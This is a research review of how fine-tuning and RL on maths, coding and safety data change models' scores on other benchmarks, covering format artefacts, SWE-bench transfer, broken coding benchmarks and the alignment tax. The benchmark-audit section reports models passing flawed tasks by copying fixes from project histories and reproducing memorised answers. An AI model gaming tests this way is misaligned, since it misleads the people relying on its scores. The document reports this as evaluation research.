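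The index can also put models in the wrong order. Calculated from the scores, it is 86 for the SFT model with reasoning and 84 for the RL model, which improved on all four benchmarks. (The published values are 68.6 and 79.6, but they don't follow from the published scores. Nor does the RL model's published average for this group, which is 60.0 and should be 51.0.)

Dividing by the mathematics gain causes a different problem. The SFT model trained without reasoning has a non-reasoning index of −250, against −41 for the one trained with it, yet its relative losses on the non-reasoning benchmarks were smaller, averaging 45% rather than 65%. Its index is worse because its mathematics scores rose by an average of only 18%, and −45/18 is about −2.5. The index is a reasonable measure of loss per unit of improvement in mathematics, but a badly misleading measure of how much the model lost overall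 on those benchmarks.

In the audit, the same division gives LIMO-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B nearly equal published indices, −6.7 and −6.8, although LIMO lost 3.2 points on IFEval and DAPO lost 24.0. DAPO's low starting scores in mathematics made its relative gain there very large, and dividing by that gain makes its losses look very small. The audit's highest non-reasoning index, 104.5, belongs to a small RL model whose four non-reasoning scores each moved by less than 2 points. Its CoQA score rose from 0.3 to 1.3, which counts as a gain of 333%, while its IFEval score fell from 30.7 to 28.9. Its base model scored 0.0 on both years of the AIME, which would make the formula divide by zero, so the published index can be reproduced only by excluding those two benchmarks.

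Reporting the change in points on each benchmark avoids these problems. It takes up more room, but a reader can immediately see that a model gained 39 points on one test and lost 27 on another.

### Why SFT might do more damage

Huan and colleagues propose that SFT moves the model further from its starting point than RL does. To measure this, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

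KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y)).

Here p and q are the probabilities that two models give to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The divergence is zero when the models agree exactly. On IFEval prompts, it was 0.283 between the base model and the SFT model without reasoning, and 0.019 between the base model and the RL model. Huan and colleagues also had each trained model write text and checked how the base model would have ranked each token. On average, tokens moved by about one place in the ranking for the RL model and by 10.6 places for the SFT model without reasoning.

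A third measure fits the explanation less well. Huan and colleagues used principal component analysis to summarise the models' internal activations, the numbers that pass between layers, and measured how far the centre had moved. On non-reasoning tasks the shift was 113.7 for SFT without reasoning, 38.2 for SFT with reasoning and 36.9 for RL. If this shift caused the damage, SFT with reasoning should have done about as well as RL, but it lost the most.

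Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested the idea more thoroughly. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, then measured its performance on six unrelated benchmarks. Because a method that teaches a model less may also damage its other skills less, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared SFT and RL at equal performance on the new task. RL still preserved far more of the model's earlier abilities. When the training task was mathematics, even small gains from SFT came with a sharp fall on the unrelated benchmarks.

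Their explanation is that many different models can solve the same task, and RL tends to find one close to the model it started from. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in a short form 60% of the time, correctly in a long form 30% of the time, and wrongly 10% of the time. RL with a reward for correctness can keep the two correct forms in proportion, at 67% and 33%. SFT on examples that all use the long form pushes the long form's share towards 100%. If it reached 100%, both models would be right every time, but the divergence of the new model from the old would be ln(1/0.9), or 0.11, after RL and ln(1/0.3), or 1.20, after SFT.

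To test whether divergence governs forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small task in which a network had to classify a handwritten digit as odd or even and could answer with any digit of the same parity. They tracked its performance on classifying pictures of clothing, which it had learned earlier. The divergence from the original network, measured on the new task alone, accounted for 96% of the variance in forgetting, whether the training was SFT or RL. Changes in weights or internal activations accounted for between 34% and 58%. In the language models, divergence accounted for 71%.

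The best evidence comes from experiments that changed the training examples. When Shenfeld and colleagues ran SFT on the correct labels closest to the original network's own answers, the network forgot less than it did under RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model did about as well as RL. An RL method that learned only from the model's correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, preserved old skills about as well as ordinary RL. So forgetting seems to depend less on whether the training is SFT or RL than on whether the examples resemble what the model would have written.

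This account describes well which training runs do damage, but Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why a larger shift on the new task disrupts old skills, or whether the relationship holds for the largest models. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers a partial explanation of the disruption, based on a simplified mathematical model. Even when every example is correct, SFT also fits the examples' style, and learning the style can shift the boundary between the model's right and wrong answers on earlier tasks.

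RL also has a practical weakness, since the model has to produce some good answers before there is anything to reward. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) notes that RL often stalls on harder problems unless good demonstrations come first, while SFT does well on them. A developer may therefore have to accept some of SFT's side effects.

### Replications

Other groups have found the same broad pattern. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compares SFT and RL on identical data with two other Qwen models. RL again transferred well to other subjects, while SFT sometimes lowered performance in them. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that SFT cut general scores by an average of 33.2 points. In one of its tests, the model must solve a mathematics problem under an extra condition, such as writing only in lowercase. After SFT,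 the share of correct solutions rose from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model failed to follow the conditions.

The closest replication, by Cheng and colleagues, makes RL look less safe. They used the same source of mathematics problems with Qwen3-14B-Base and with Gemma-3-12B, a Google model already trained to follow instructions. SFT again did the most damage, lowering IFEval scores from 66.2 to 22.0 in Qwen and from 69.3 to 23.9 in Gemma. But RL also lowered Qwen's scores, to 59.6 on IFEval and from 30.9 to 22.7 on using software tools. Gemma's tool score rose from 43.3 to 52.6 after RL. This time SFT also improved Qwen's mathematics much more than RL did, with 63.0 on the 2024 AIME against 33.1, so RL may have preserved other skills better partly because it changed the model less.

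Cheng and colleagues attribute these mixed results to the methods a model chooses. They collected 16 answers from Qwen to each of 240 questions, before and after RL, and sorted them by method, such as algebra or exhaustive search. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. In their theory, RL makes a model favour the methods that worked on the training problems, including on other tasks that the model treats as similar. Scores would then rise on tasks where those methods work and fall on tasks that need a different one. If that is right, the mathematics score alone is not enough to predict which other scores will fall.

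Training on skills other than mathematics can also cause this kind of damage, and some skills suffer much more than others. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) used SFT to teach tool use to four small models in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. IFEval scores fell by 8 to 13 points in all four, while scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than 2.5 points. A developer who checked for side effects with MMLU alone would have missed most of the loss.

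Zhu and colleagues also tried an earlier method in which the model learns from its own outputs, which should do little harm according to *RL's Razor*. It usually preserved more of the model's existing skills than SFT did. However, it lowered Qwen3-8B-Base's IFEval score from 40.8 to 17.1, while plain SFT lowered it to 33.1. With Llama-3.1-8B, it preserved the IFEval score almost perfectly but made the model worse at tool use, the skill it was meant to teach.

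### Longer training can reverse the result

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) present the strongest challenge to the case against SFT in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics solutions with long reasoning. After one pass through the data, the model showed large gains in mathematics but small gains or losses elsewhere, as Huan and colleagues had found after one and a half passes. With further training, many of the scores that had dipped recovered, and after eight passes they were above the base model's.

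| Benchmark | Base | After eight passes |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.7 | 66.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5 | 55.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 44.1 | 63.3 |
| IFEval | 64.2 | 68.9 |
| HaluEval | 54.7 | 72.8 |

Repeating a small set of examples helped more than training once on a larger set. Over the same 640 training steps, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 61.7 on the AIME and 63.4 on IFEval, while one pass through 20,000 gave 48.0 and 59.8. Ren and colleagues suggest that a model first copies the length of the example solutions and only later learns to use the reasoning in them. The model's replies were longest when its scores were lowest, and became shorter as the scores recovered.

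The recovery depends on the model and the data. The smallest of four Qwen3 models gained little or got worse on every benchmark, even late in training. InternLM2.5-20B, from another developer, finished with a score of 46.9 on IFEval, below its base model's 51.1. When Ren and colleagues replaced the solutions with short human-written ones of mixed quality, Qwen3-14B lost 11 points on IFEval and 17 on LiveCodeBench without improving at mathematics. Even the successful runs made the models more likely to help with harmful requests.

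Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with RL on the same questions, with the same number of updates. SFT scored higher on all five reasoning benchmarks, and results on the others were mixed, though the two runs used different amounts of computing power. It is therefore too simple to say that SFT damages other skills and RL doesn't. A checkpoint's mathematics score doesn't show whether its other scores are in the dip or past it, so a developer has to test them.

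### Lost ability or the wrong format

Some of the losses are too large to be losses of ability. HaluEval asks for a yes-or-no judgement, so a model that guessed would score about 50. The SFT model with reasoning scored 2.3. Getting nearly every question wrong would require knowing the answers and giving the opposite, so the scoring program probably could not find a usable answer in most of the SFT model's replies. The base model's 35.7 is also below the level of guessing, which suggests that the program could not find a usable answer in some of its replies either.

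Huan and colleagues' tests of the official Qwen3-14B, whose reasoning users can switch on or off, support this. The model scored 5.5 on HaluEval and 42.9 on IFEval with reasoning on, and 70.7 and 90.5 with it off. Both sets of scores come from the same weights, so forgetting can't explain the difference. The model's IFEval score with reasoning on is almost the same as the 42.3 of the SFT model with reasoning.

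In one example that Huan and colleagues published, the prompt asked for a resignation email and told the model to repeat the request before writing anything else. The SFT model broke that rule by beginning with "Okay, so I need to write an email", then repeated itself for thousands of tokens and never wrote the email. Removing the reasoning before scoring would eliminate the first failure, but the email would still be missing.

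Ren and colleagues do remove the reasoning before scoring IFEval. Their model lost 4.4 points after one pass through 20,000 examples, compared with 26.9 in the study by Huan and colleagues. The two runs differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that scoring the reasoning text accounts for much of the 26.9-point loss.

Another check is to score the model without written replies. Cheng and colleagues did this for HEAD-QA and MC-TACO by comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible answers. After SFT, Qwen's scores on HaluEval and a set of science questions, which both required written replies, fell to 0.0. But its HEAD-QA score went from 36.1 to 36.4, and its MC-TACO score from 50.0 to 66.7.

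But format can't explain all of the losses. Gemma fell on both probability-scored tests after SFT, by 4.9 and 9.1 points. In the study by Huan and colleagues, the SFT model trained without long reasoning did almost as badly on HaluEval as the one trained with it, and slightly worse on IFEval, so long reasoning can't be the only cause. The published scores aren't enough to work out how much of the losses came from format and how much from ability. Format probably explains most of the collapse on HaluEval, while the fall on IFEval looks like a mixture of the two.

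The same doubt applies to gains. In Cheng and colleagues' study, RL on mathematics raised Qwen's CoQA score from 11.8 to 53.6. Mathematics problems are unlikely to have taught the model that much about reading. More likely, the base model could already read the passages and RL made its answers easier to score, as happened with the boxed answers to science questions.

When a score falls because of answer format, the loss may be fairly easy to undo. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) concludes that RL after SFT mainly restores general skills that SFT had damaged, rather than creating new ones. That would be hard to explain if SFT had erased those skills. A developer who sees a sudden fall can start by removing the reasoning text, scoring by probability where the benchmark allows it, and reading some of the replies. If the answers are correct but in the wrong place, changing the settings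 may be enough, but a model that can no longer produce the right answers needs different training.

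## Experiments that train for one coding benchmark and test other coding tasks

Coding tasks resemble one another much more than mathematics resembles reading. A programmer who gets better at fixing bugs in a large program will usually get better at writing new parts of it too. Shibaev and colleagues tested whether this also holds for models that other teams had trained to do well on SWE-bench Verified.

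### SWE-bench Verified and three tasks from Django

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each comes from an issue (a report that something in the software is broken or missing) that a programmer later resolved. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that hidden tests check that the issue is resolved and that nothing else has broken, and the model gets credit only if all of them pass. Models usually work on these problems as agents, inside a program called a scaffold that lets them search files, run commands and edit code over many steps.

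Django, a framework for building websites, supplies 46% of the problems. Shibaev and colleagues reasoned that if training for SWE-bench taught a general skill, the skill should also help with other work on Django's code. They built three tasks from a version of Django dating from April 2022:

- In method generation, the model sees a file with one method (a function that belongs to a class) missing, reads a description of what the method should do, and writes it.
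- In method completion, it sees the first half of a method, with no added description, and writes the rest.
- In program repair, it sees a file containing one faulty method, along with the error output from Django's tests, and has to find the method and rewrite it.

The model gets one attempt at each item and no scaffold. All three tasks use the same 359 methods, which have a median length of four lines. To find out which of Django's own tests depend on a method, the researchers replaced its body with a line that returns nothing and recorded which tests failed. An answer counts as correct if it passes all of those tests. Most of the faulty methods in the repair task were wrong answers from three Qwen3 models of different sizes.

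The researchers kept another 3,180 methods for their own training experiments. Classes in Django often inherit code from each other, so the researchers put related classes on the same side of the split so that a model couldn't learn a test answer from a closely related class. This doesn't protect against earlier exposure, because Django's code is public and the Qwen models may well have been pretrained on it. If so, some of their scores reflect memory. To test on tasks less similar to the training data, the researchers added 341 recent self-contained programming problems from LiveCodeBench.

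### What seven checkpoints gained and lost

All seven public checkpoints were trained on issue-fixing, most of them by SFT on recorded sessions of an agent fixing issues. The table shows each checkpoint's change in points from its base model.

| Checkpoint | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
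| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Every checkpoint improved on SWE-bench, by 13 to 33 points, but scores fell in 18 of the 28 comparisons on other tasks, and no checkpoint improved on all four of those tasks. OpenHands LM 32B gained 30.2 points on SWE-bench and lost 33.4 points on program repair, even though both involve fixing bugs.

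Shibaev and colleagues then trained two Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on each Django task separately. All six resulting models improved by 5.3 to 23.1 points on the task they were trained on, but 13 of their 18 scores on other tasks fell. Training the larger model on completion raised its completion score from 60.2 to 74.7 and cut its repair score from 47.4 to 24.5. The researchers used one ordinary training recipe and tested only the final checkpoint, so they could not see whether longer training would reverse the losses, as it did for Ren and colleagues in mathematics.

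### Is "no transfer" the right conclusion?

Shibaev and colleagues conclude that training for SWE-bench produces little transfer to other coding tasks. Scores fell in 18 of 28 cases, which is weak support for this. If the changes were independent and equally likely to be up or down, there would be 18 or more falls about 9% of the time. The changes aren't independent either. Four of the checkpoints share a base model, so if that model happened to score unusually well on repair, all four would seem to have got worse. Each score also comes from a single run, and with 359 items the margin of error is several points. DeepSWE-Preview's gain of 0.3 on method generation is one extra method.

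The results are much more regular when sorted by task. Method generation rose in six of the seven checkpoints, while completion and repair each fell in six of seven. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight on any one task, but less than 1% of the time on three or more of the four tasks. The true figure is higher because the checkpoints share base models. The researchers' own training runs show a similar pattern. When they trained the larger model on repair, its generation score rose by 5.0 points, not far below the 7.0 it gained from training on generation itself. But repair fell in all four models trained on one of the other two Django tasks.

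So the training helps one task but seems to hurt two others. Two checkpoints, SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands LM 32B, account for 87% of the net loss on the Django tasks. On average, the other five gained 2.6 points on generation, lost 3.7 on completion and lost 3.6 on repair.

Those two checkpoints are also the ones that sometimes failed to follow the required format. SWE-agent-LM-7B's generation score fell from 52.9 to 5.9 largely because it wrapped its answers in agent-style tags, so the scoring program could not run them. This happened with 113 methods that the base model had got right. Across all seven checkpoints, 47.2% of the answers that went from right to wrong did so because of formatting or parsing errors. The rest contained ordinary programming mistakes.

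A test in the paper's appendix complicates the conclusion more than anything above. Shibaev and colleagues repeated method generation inside a scaffold, where the model had to open the file itself and finish within ten steps.

| Model | No scaffold | Scaffold, ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (base) | 52.9 | 0.0 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 5.9 | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (base) | 64.1 | 8.6 |
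| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 66.6 | 39.6 |

Training seems to have lowered the small model's score by 47 points without the scaffold, but with the scaffold the model gained 24.5 points on the same methods. Still, the trained models wrote Django methods no better than their base models did when simply shown the file. Given 75 steps, SWE-agent-LM-32B reached 63.5, about what its base model gets in one attempt without a scaffold. These two models seem to have mainly learned how to work as agents. This skill carries over to other agent tasks, but it doesn't help, and can even hurt, when the task is to return a single block of code.

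### Studies that find wider transfer

If that explanation is right, the same checkpoints should do better on new tasks when they can work as agents. *Hybrid-Gym* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents on two kinds of work besides issue-fixing: writing tests that reproduce a reported bug, and building a software library from scratch. Two of the agents are checkpoints that Shibaev and colleagues also tested. All the models below started from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

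| Model | Issue-fixing (SWE-bench Verified) | Writing tests | Building libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.0 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | 34.4 | 4.4 | 11.6 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 40.2 | 10.6 | 12.4 |
| SWE-Play | 31.2 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Hybrid-Gym | 32.4 | 16.9 | 13.5 |

Both checkpoints that were trained on issue-fixing improved at building libraries. Even SWE-agent-LM-7B, which did badly on the Django tasks, scored 9.3 on library building, compared with 4.8 for its base model. On test-writing, one of the 32B checkpoints improved slightly and the other lost half its score.

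In *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments*, Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig (2025) trained the SWE-Play model on all three kinds of work. It scored 9 points lower than SWE-agent-LM-32B on SWE-bench but higher on both of the other tasks. A developer who compared the two on SWE-bench alone would have picked the less versatile model.

Hybrid-Gym's training included no issue-fixing. Xie and colleagues instead had the model do simpler exercises, such as finding a function from its description and leaving a comment there, or listing the other functions it calls. SWE-bench scores still rose by 25.4 points. To find out why, they varied the exercises and tested the resulting models on an easier subset of SWE-bench. Scores fell sharply when they removed the file-editing steps from the training sessions. Training on self-contained programming problems transferred poorly, even when the problems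 were placed inside a dummy project that resembled a real one. Training on the 12 projects that SWE-bench uses gave no advantage over training on others.

This last result weakens the reasoning behind the Django tasks. Shibaev and colleagues expected transfer to these tasks because the code was the same, but the experiments by Xie and colleagues suggest that transfer depends much less on familiar code than on a familiar way of working. A scaffolded task on software new to the model may be closer to SWE-bench than a one-shot task on Django.

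Training on tasks outside programming can even transfer to coding. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) reports that a model trained on office tasks that included no software engineering went from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind as SWE-bench Verified. Its score on a separate benchmark of software tool use rose from 22.2% to 31.8%. Office work and issue-fixing both require long sequences of actions with tools, so practice at one could plausibly help with the other. The paper cautions that the benchmark gain doesn't show what changed in the model's behaviour.

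However, learning to work as an agent can't explain all the transfer. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) used RL to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct only on issue-fixing, leaving out every project that appears in SWE-bench. During training, the model saw the relevant files, wrote an edit and received a reward for how closely the edit matched the real fix, so it did not act as an agent. They also trained an SFT version, starting from the same issues but adding general coding and conversation data.

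| Benchmark | Base | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (short functions) | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| CRUXEval-I (working out a program's input) | 60.5 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| CRUXEval-O (working out a program's output) | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| MATH, strict format | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| MATH, lenient format | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

The RL model improved on all of these, and its scores on a benchmark of using software libraries stayed the same. The SFT model got worse on several. As in the mathematics experiments, format inflates both effects. With strict scoring of MATH, RL seems to add 10.5 points and SFT to subtract 9.2, but when the scoring program also accepts boxed answers, RL adds only 2.8 and SFT adds 0.8. The gains on CRUXEval are harder to dismiss because they are large, they appear after both kinds of training, and fixing bugs could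 reasonably teach a model to follow a program step by step.

Format also must have contributed much of the gain on the target task, because the software could apply only correctly formatted edits. Before training, the model produced a correctly formatted edit for only 12.2% of the SWE-bench problems and solved 5.4%. After RL, it produced one for 95.6% and solved 34.8%. The success rate among correctly formatted edits fell from 44% to 36%, but this does not show that RL made the model worse at fixing bugs, because the untrained model may have managed the format mainly on easier problems.

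Wei and colleagues' results raise the possibility that RL transfers better than SFT in coding, as it often did in mathematics. DeepSWE-Preview fits this pattern. According to Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), its makers trained it by RL alone, on about 4,500 tasks from which they had removed SWE-bench's projects. It is the only one of the seven checkpoints whose score didn't fall on any Django task, but it is also the only one that started from Qwen3-32B, so its base model could be the reason.

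SFT on issue-fixing can also come with broad gains when it starts from a model with no post-training. *daVinci-Env* (2026) reports that after such training, Qwen2.5-32B-Base improved from 61.4 to 90.5 on HumanEval and from 58.0 to 66.2 on MATH-500, and none of the model's nine scores fell. An earlier project, *daVinci-Dev* (2026), also found gains on science and coding benchmarks after training on software engineering data.

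But some of these gains may only reflect practice at giving usable answers, as in the mathematics experiments. The HumanEval results in *daVinci-Env* suggest this, because the trained 32B model scored 14 points higher than a 72B model given the same training. The larger model was better at fixing issues, so it was probably not that much worse at writing short functions. A comparison with the same base model trained on unrelated conversations would show how much of the gain came from the software engineering data. Most of the checkpoints that Shibaev and colleagues tested started from models that had already learned to follow instructions, so they had less to gain from practice at giving usable answers.

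### Models far apart and models close together

Shibaev and colleagues accept that a single benchmark can distinguish between models of very different ability, and the results on their own tasks mostly support this. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 88.0 on generation, 76.6 on completion and 78.3 on repair. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much smaller and older model, scored 64.1, 60.2 and 47.4.

Even this rule has exceptions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is far more capable overall than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, beat it by 30 points on generation and 50 on repair, but both scored 51 on completion. Someone who ran only the completion task would have badly underestimated Gemini.

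The four checkpoints built on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B are much closer together, with SWE-bench scores between 34.4 and 40.2. SWE-agent-LM-32B scores highest on SWE-bench but does not lead on any of the other four tasks, while R2EGym-32B-Agent scores lowest and leads on two. Many of the gaps are small enough to be noise, but OpenHands LM 32B, which is third on SWE-bench, 3 points behind the leader, scores 13.9 on repair while the other three score about 40.

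The ranking of two base models can also reverse from one coding task to another. Qwen3-32B scores higher than Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on SWE-bench (23.0 to 7.0) and LiveCodeBench (61.0 to 28.2), but lower on method completion (43.5 to 60.2). Shibaev and colleagues call this evidence suggestive because it comes from one pair of models. The reversal would still matter to a company that wanted a model to finish lines of code as its programmers type.

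### Does the field correct itself?

One reply is that researchers replace benchmarks once they stop being useful. HumanEval covered only short functions, so researchers built SWE-bench, and LiveCodeBench keeps adding new problems so that models can't have seen the answers. Shibaev and colleagues doubt that researchers replace benchmarks fast enough. Concerns about leaked answers and faulty tests in SWE-bench appeared in 2024, yet it remained the most popular benchmark of its kind.

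In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had created from the original SWE-bench. Its engineers had examined 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. Many of the tests rejected correct solutions, for example because they required a function name that the issue never mentioned. Leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had also memorised some of the answers. For example, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one Django issue when given a fragment of the issue.

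OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that advice five months later, after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. The best score among leading models had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Because 80.3% is more than the share of tasks OpenAI considers sound, models must have been passing some of the broken ones. Some tests were too weak to catch an incomplete fix. Some models had also passed by copying solutions from the projects' histories, and Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark for that reason, The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports. An independent audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. The auditor reported the problem to the maintainers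 and got no reply.

The field corrects its benchmarks slowly, and the first replacement had some of the same faults. Even a flawless replacement would not have solved the problem Shibaev and colleagues describe. In SWE-bench Pro, as in its predecessor, a model must change an existing project so that hidden tests pass. A model that got better at this and worse at completing methods would look like a better coding model on either benchmark.

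## What alignment and safety training does to other scores

Training a model to be helpful, honest or harmless is meant to change its behaviour, so any change in its reading or mathematics scores is a side effect. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues (2021) with the first study of the alignment tax. OpenAI measured the tax in 2022 on a much larger model.

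### The first measurements

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model meant to do what users ask. Contractors wrote example answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their preferences. Finally, OpenAI trained GPT-3 with reinforcement learning, using the reward model's prediction as the reward. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

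But scores fell on several public benchmarks. These included SQuAD (questions about a passage), DROP (questions that also require counting or arithmetic), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage) and a test of translation from French to English. To reduce the losses, Ouyang and colleagues mixed the RL updates with further training on the kind of text that GPT-3 had first learned from. In simplified form, this training maximises

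average reward + γ × average log-probability of ordinary text,

where γ sets how much the second term counts. A model that gets worse at predicting ordinary text now pays for it, even if people like its answers. The scores below are for the largest model, with no solved examples in the prompt.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | RLHF | RLHF mixed with ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
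| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that mixing greatly reduced the losses. With mixing, the model scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but on DROP it recovered only 2.1 of the 14.4 points it had lost.

Some of the DROP loss may come from the scoring. DROP uses the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of the model's words that are in the correct answer) with recall R (the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave):

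F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If the correct answer is "4" and the model replies "They scored 4 touchdowns", precision is 1/4, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.4. The number alone would score 1. People may well prefer the full sentence, so training on their preferences could lower a model's F1 even if its reading comprehension is unchanged.

Anthropic's results looked much better. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) applied RLHF to models of several sizes and averaged their scores on seven benchmarks. Small models scored much worse after RLHF. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on zero-shot tests, where the prompt contains only the question, and stayed level on few-shot tests, where it also contains some solved examples. TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, was the only benchmark on which the larger models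 did not improve. Models already trained on code also got better at programming after RLHF on ordinary conversations. Bai and colleagues gave "an almost-categorical no" to the question of whether alignment training compromises the capabilities of large models.

Solved examples show a model what kind of answer to give. The large models gained only when those examples were missing, so RLHF probably made them better at working this out from the question alone and taught them little science or common sense. Bai and colleagues give a similar explanation for the programming gains.

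Whether the training raised or lowered scores depended on the model's size, and Bai and colleagues warn that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. But size can't be the whole explanation. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, over three times as many as Anthropic's largest model, and its HellaSwag score fell under plain RLHF while the Anthropic model's rose. The two companies also used different training data and steps.

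The choice of benchmarks mattered too. Bai and colleagues' seven benchmarks did not include DROP, SQuAD or translation, three of the four on which Ouyang and colleagues had reported losses. Each company could have reached a different conclusion about its own model if it had used the other's benchmarks.

### Averaging the model before and after

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tracked the losses in other scores as alignment progressed. They trained a small open model, OpenLLaMA-3B, to follow instructions, then aligned it in rounds. In each round, the model generated several answers to every prompt, and they trained it on the answer that a reward model scored highest.

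As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension scores fell steadily, while common sense scores rose at first and then fell. Someone who tested only common sense would therefore have found a benefit early in the run and a smaller benefit, or a loss, later.

Lin and colleagues compared several remedies, including stopping early, penalising changes to the model's weights and penalising changes to its outputs. All of them reduced the tax, but they also reduced the reward. The best compromise came from a very simple method, which averages the weights from before and after alignment:

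θ_avg = (1 − α)θ_before + αθ_after.

If alignment moved one weight from 1.0 to 1.5, an α of 0.4 sets it to 1.2. A developer can try many values of α without further training and choose how much alignment to give up to keep more of the old ability. A refined version, which divides the network into several parts and gives each its own α, improved this trade-off further. Lin and colleagues confirmed the benefit on a larger model, Mistral-7B.

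Replaying the original training text, much as Ouyang and colleagues had done, did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks, even with four times as much replayed text as alignment data. A likely reason is that the replayed sample covered only about 0.01% of the original text.

The two teams measured the alignment tax from different starting points. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 before any post-training. Lin and colleagues compared their aligned model with one that could already follow instructions, so their figures exclude any damage from instruction training. A developer who quotes an alignment tax has to name the model used for comparison as well as the benchmarks.

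### Safety training on reasoning models

The largest losses in these studies come from reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had built from one of Qwen's instruction-following models. They used SFT to train it separately on two sets of 1,000 safety examples, going through each set five times. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with short stock reasoning and a refusal, while SafeChain has long reasoning for each question. The last column below is the percentage of 1,000 harmful prompts that the model answered harmfully, as judged by a moderation program.

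| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Mean | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| Reasoning model | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| With DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| With SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

After training on 1,000 short refusals, the model scored lower on all three benchmarks than it had before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the scores much less. Its 10-point loss on the AIME is only three problems out of 30, but the other two scores also fell, with a loss of 21 questions out of 500 on MATH-500, so a real loss is likely, though its size is uncertain.

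Reasoning training can also make a model less safe. It raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%, and a developer who ran only mathematics and science benchmarks would have missed the increase.

Huang and colleagues describe the trade-off as seemingly unavoidable, but their results for two other reasoning models fit that description less well. SafeChain cut DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1% and lowered its GPQA score by only 1.0 point, or two questions out of 198. LIMO-32B lost 8.1 points on GPQA, yet its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

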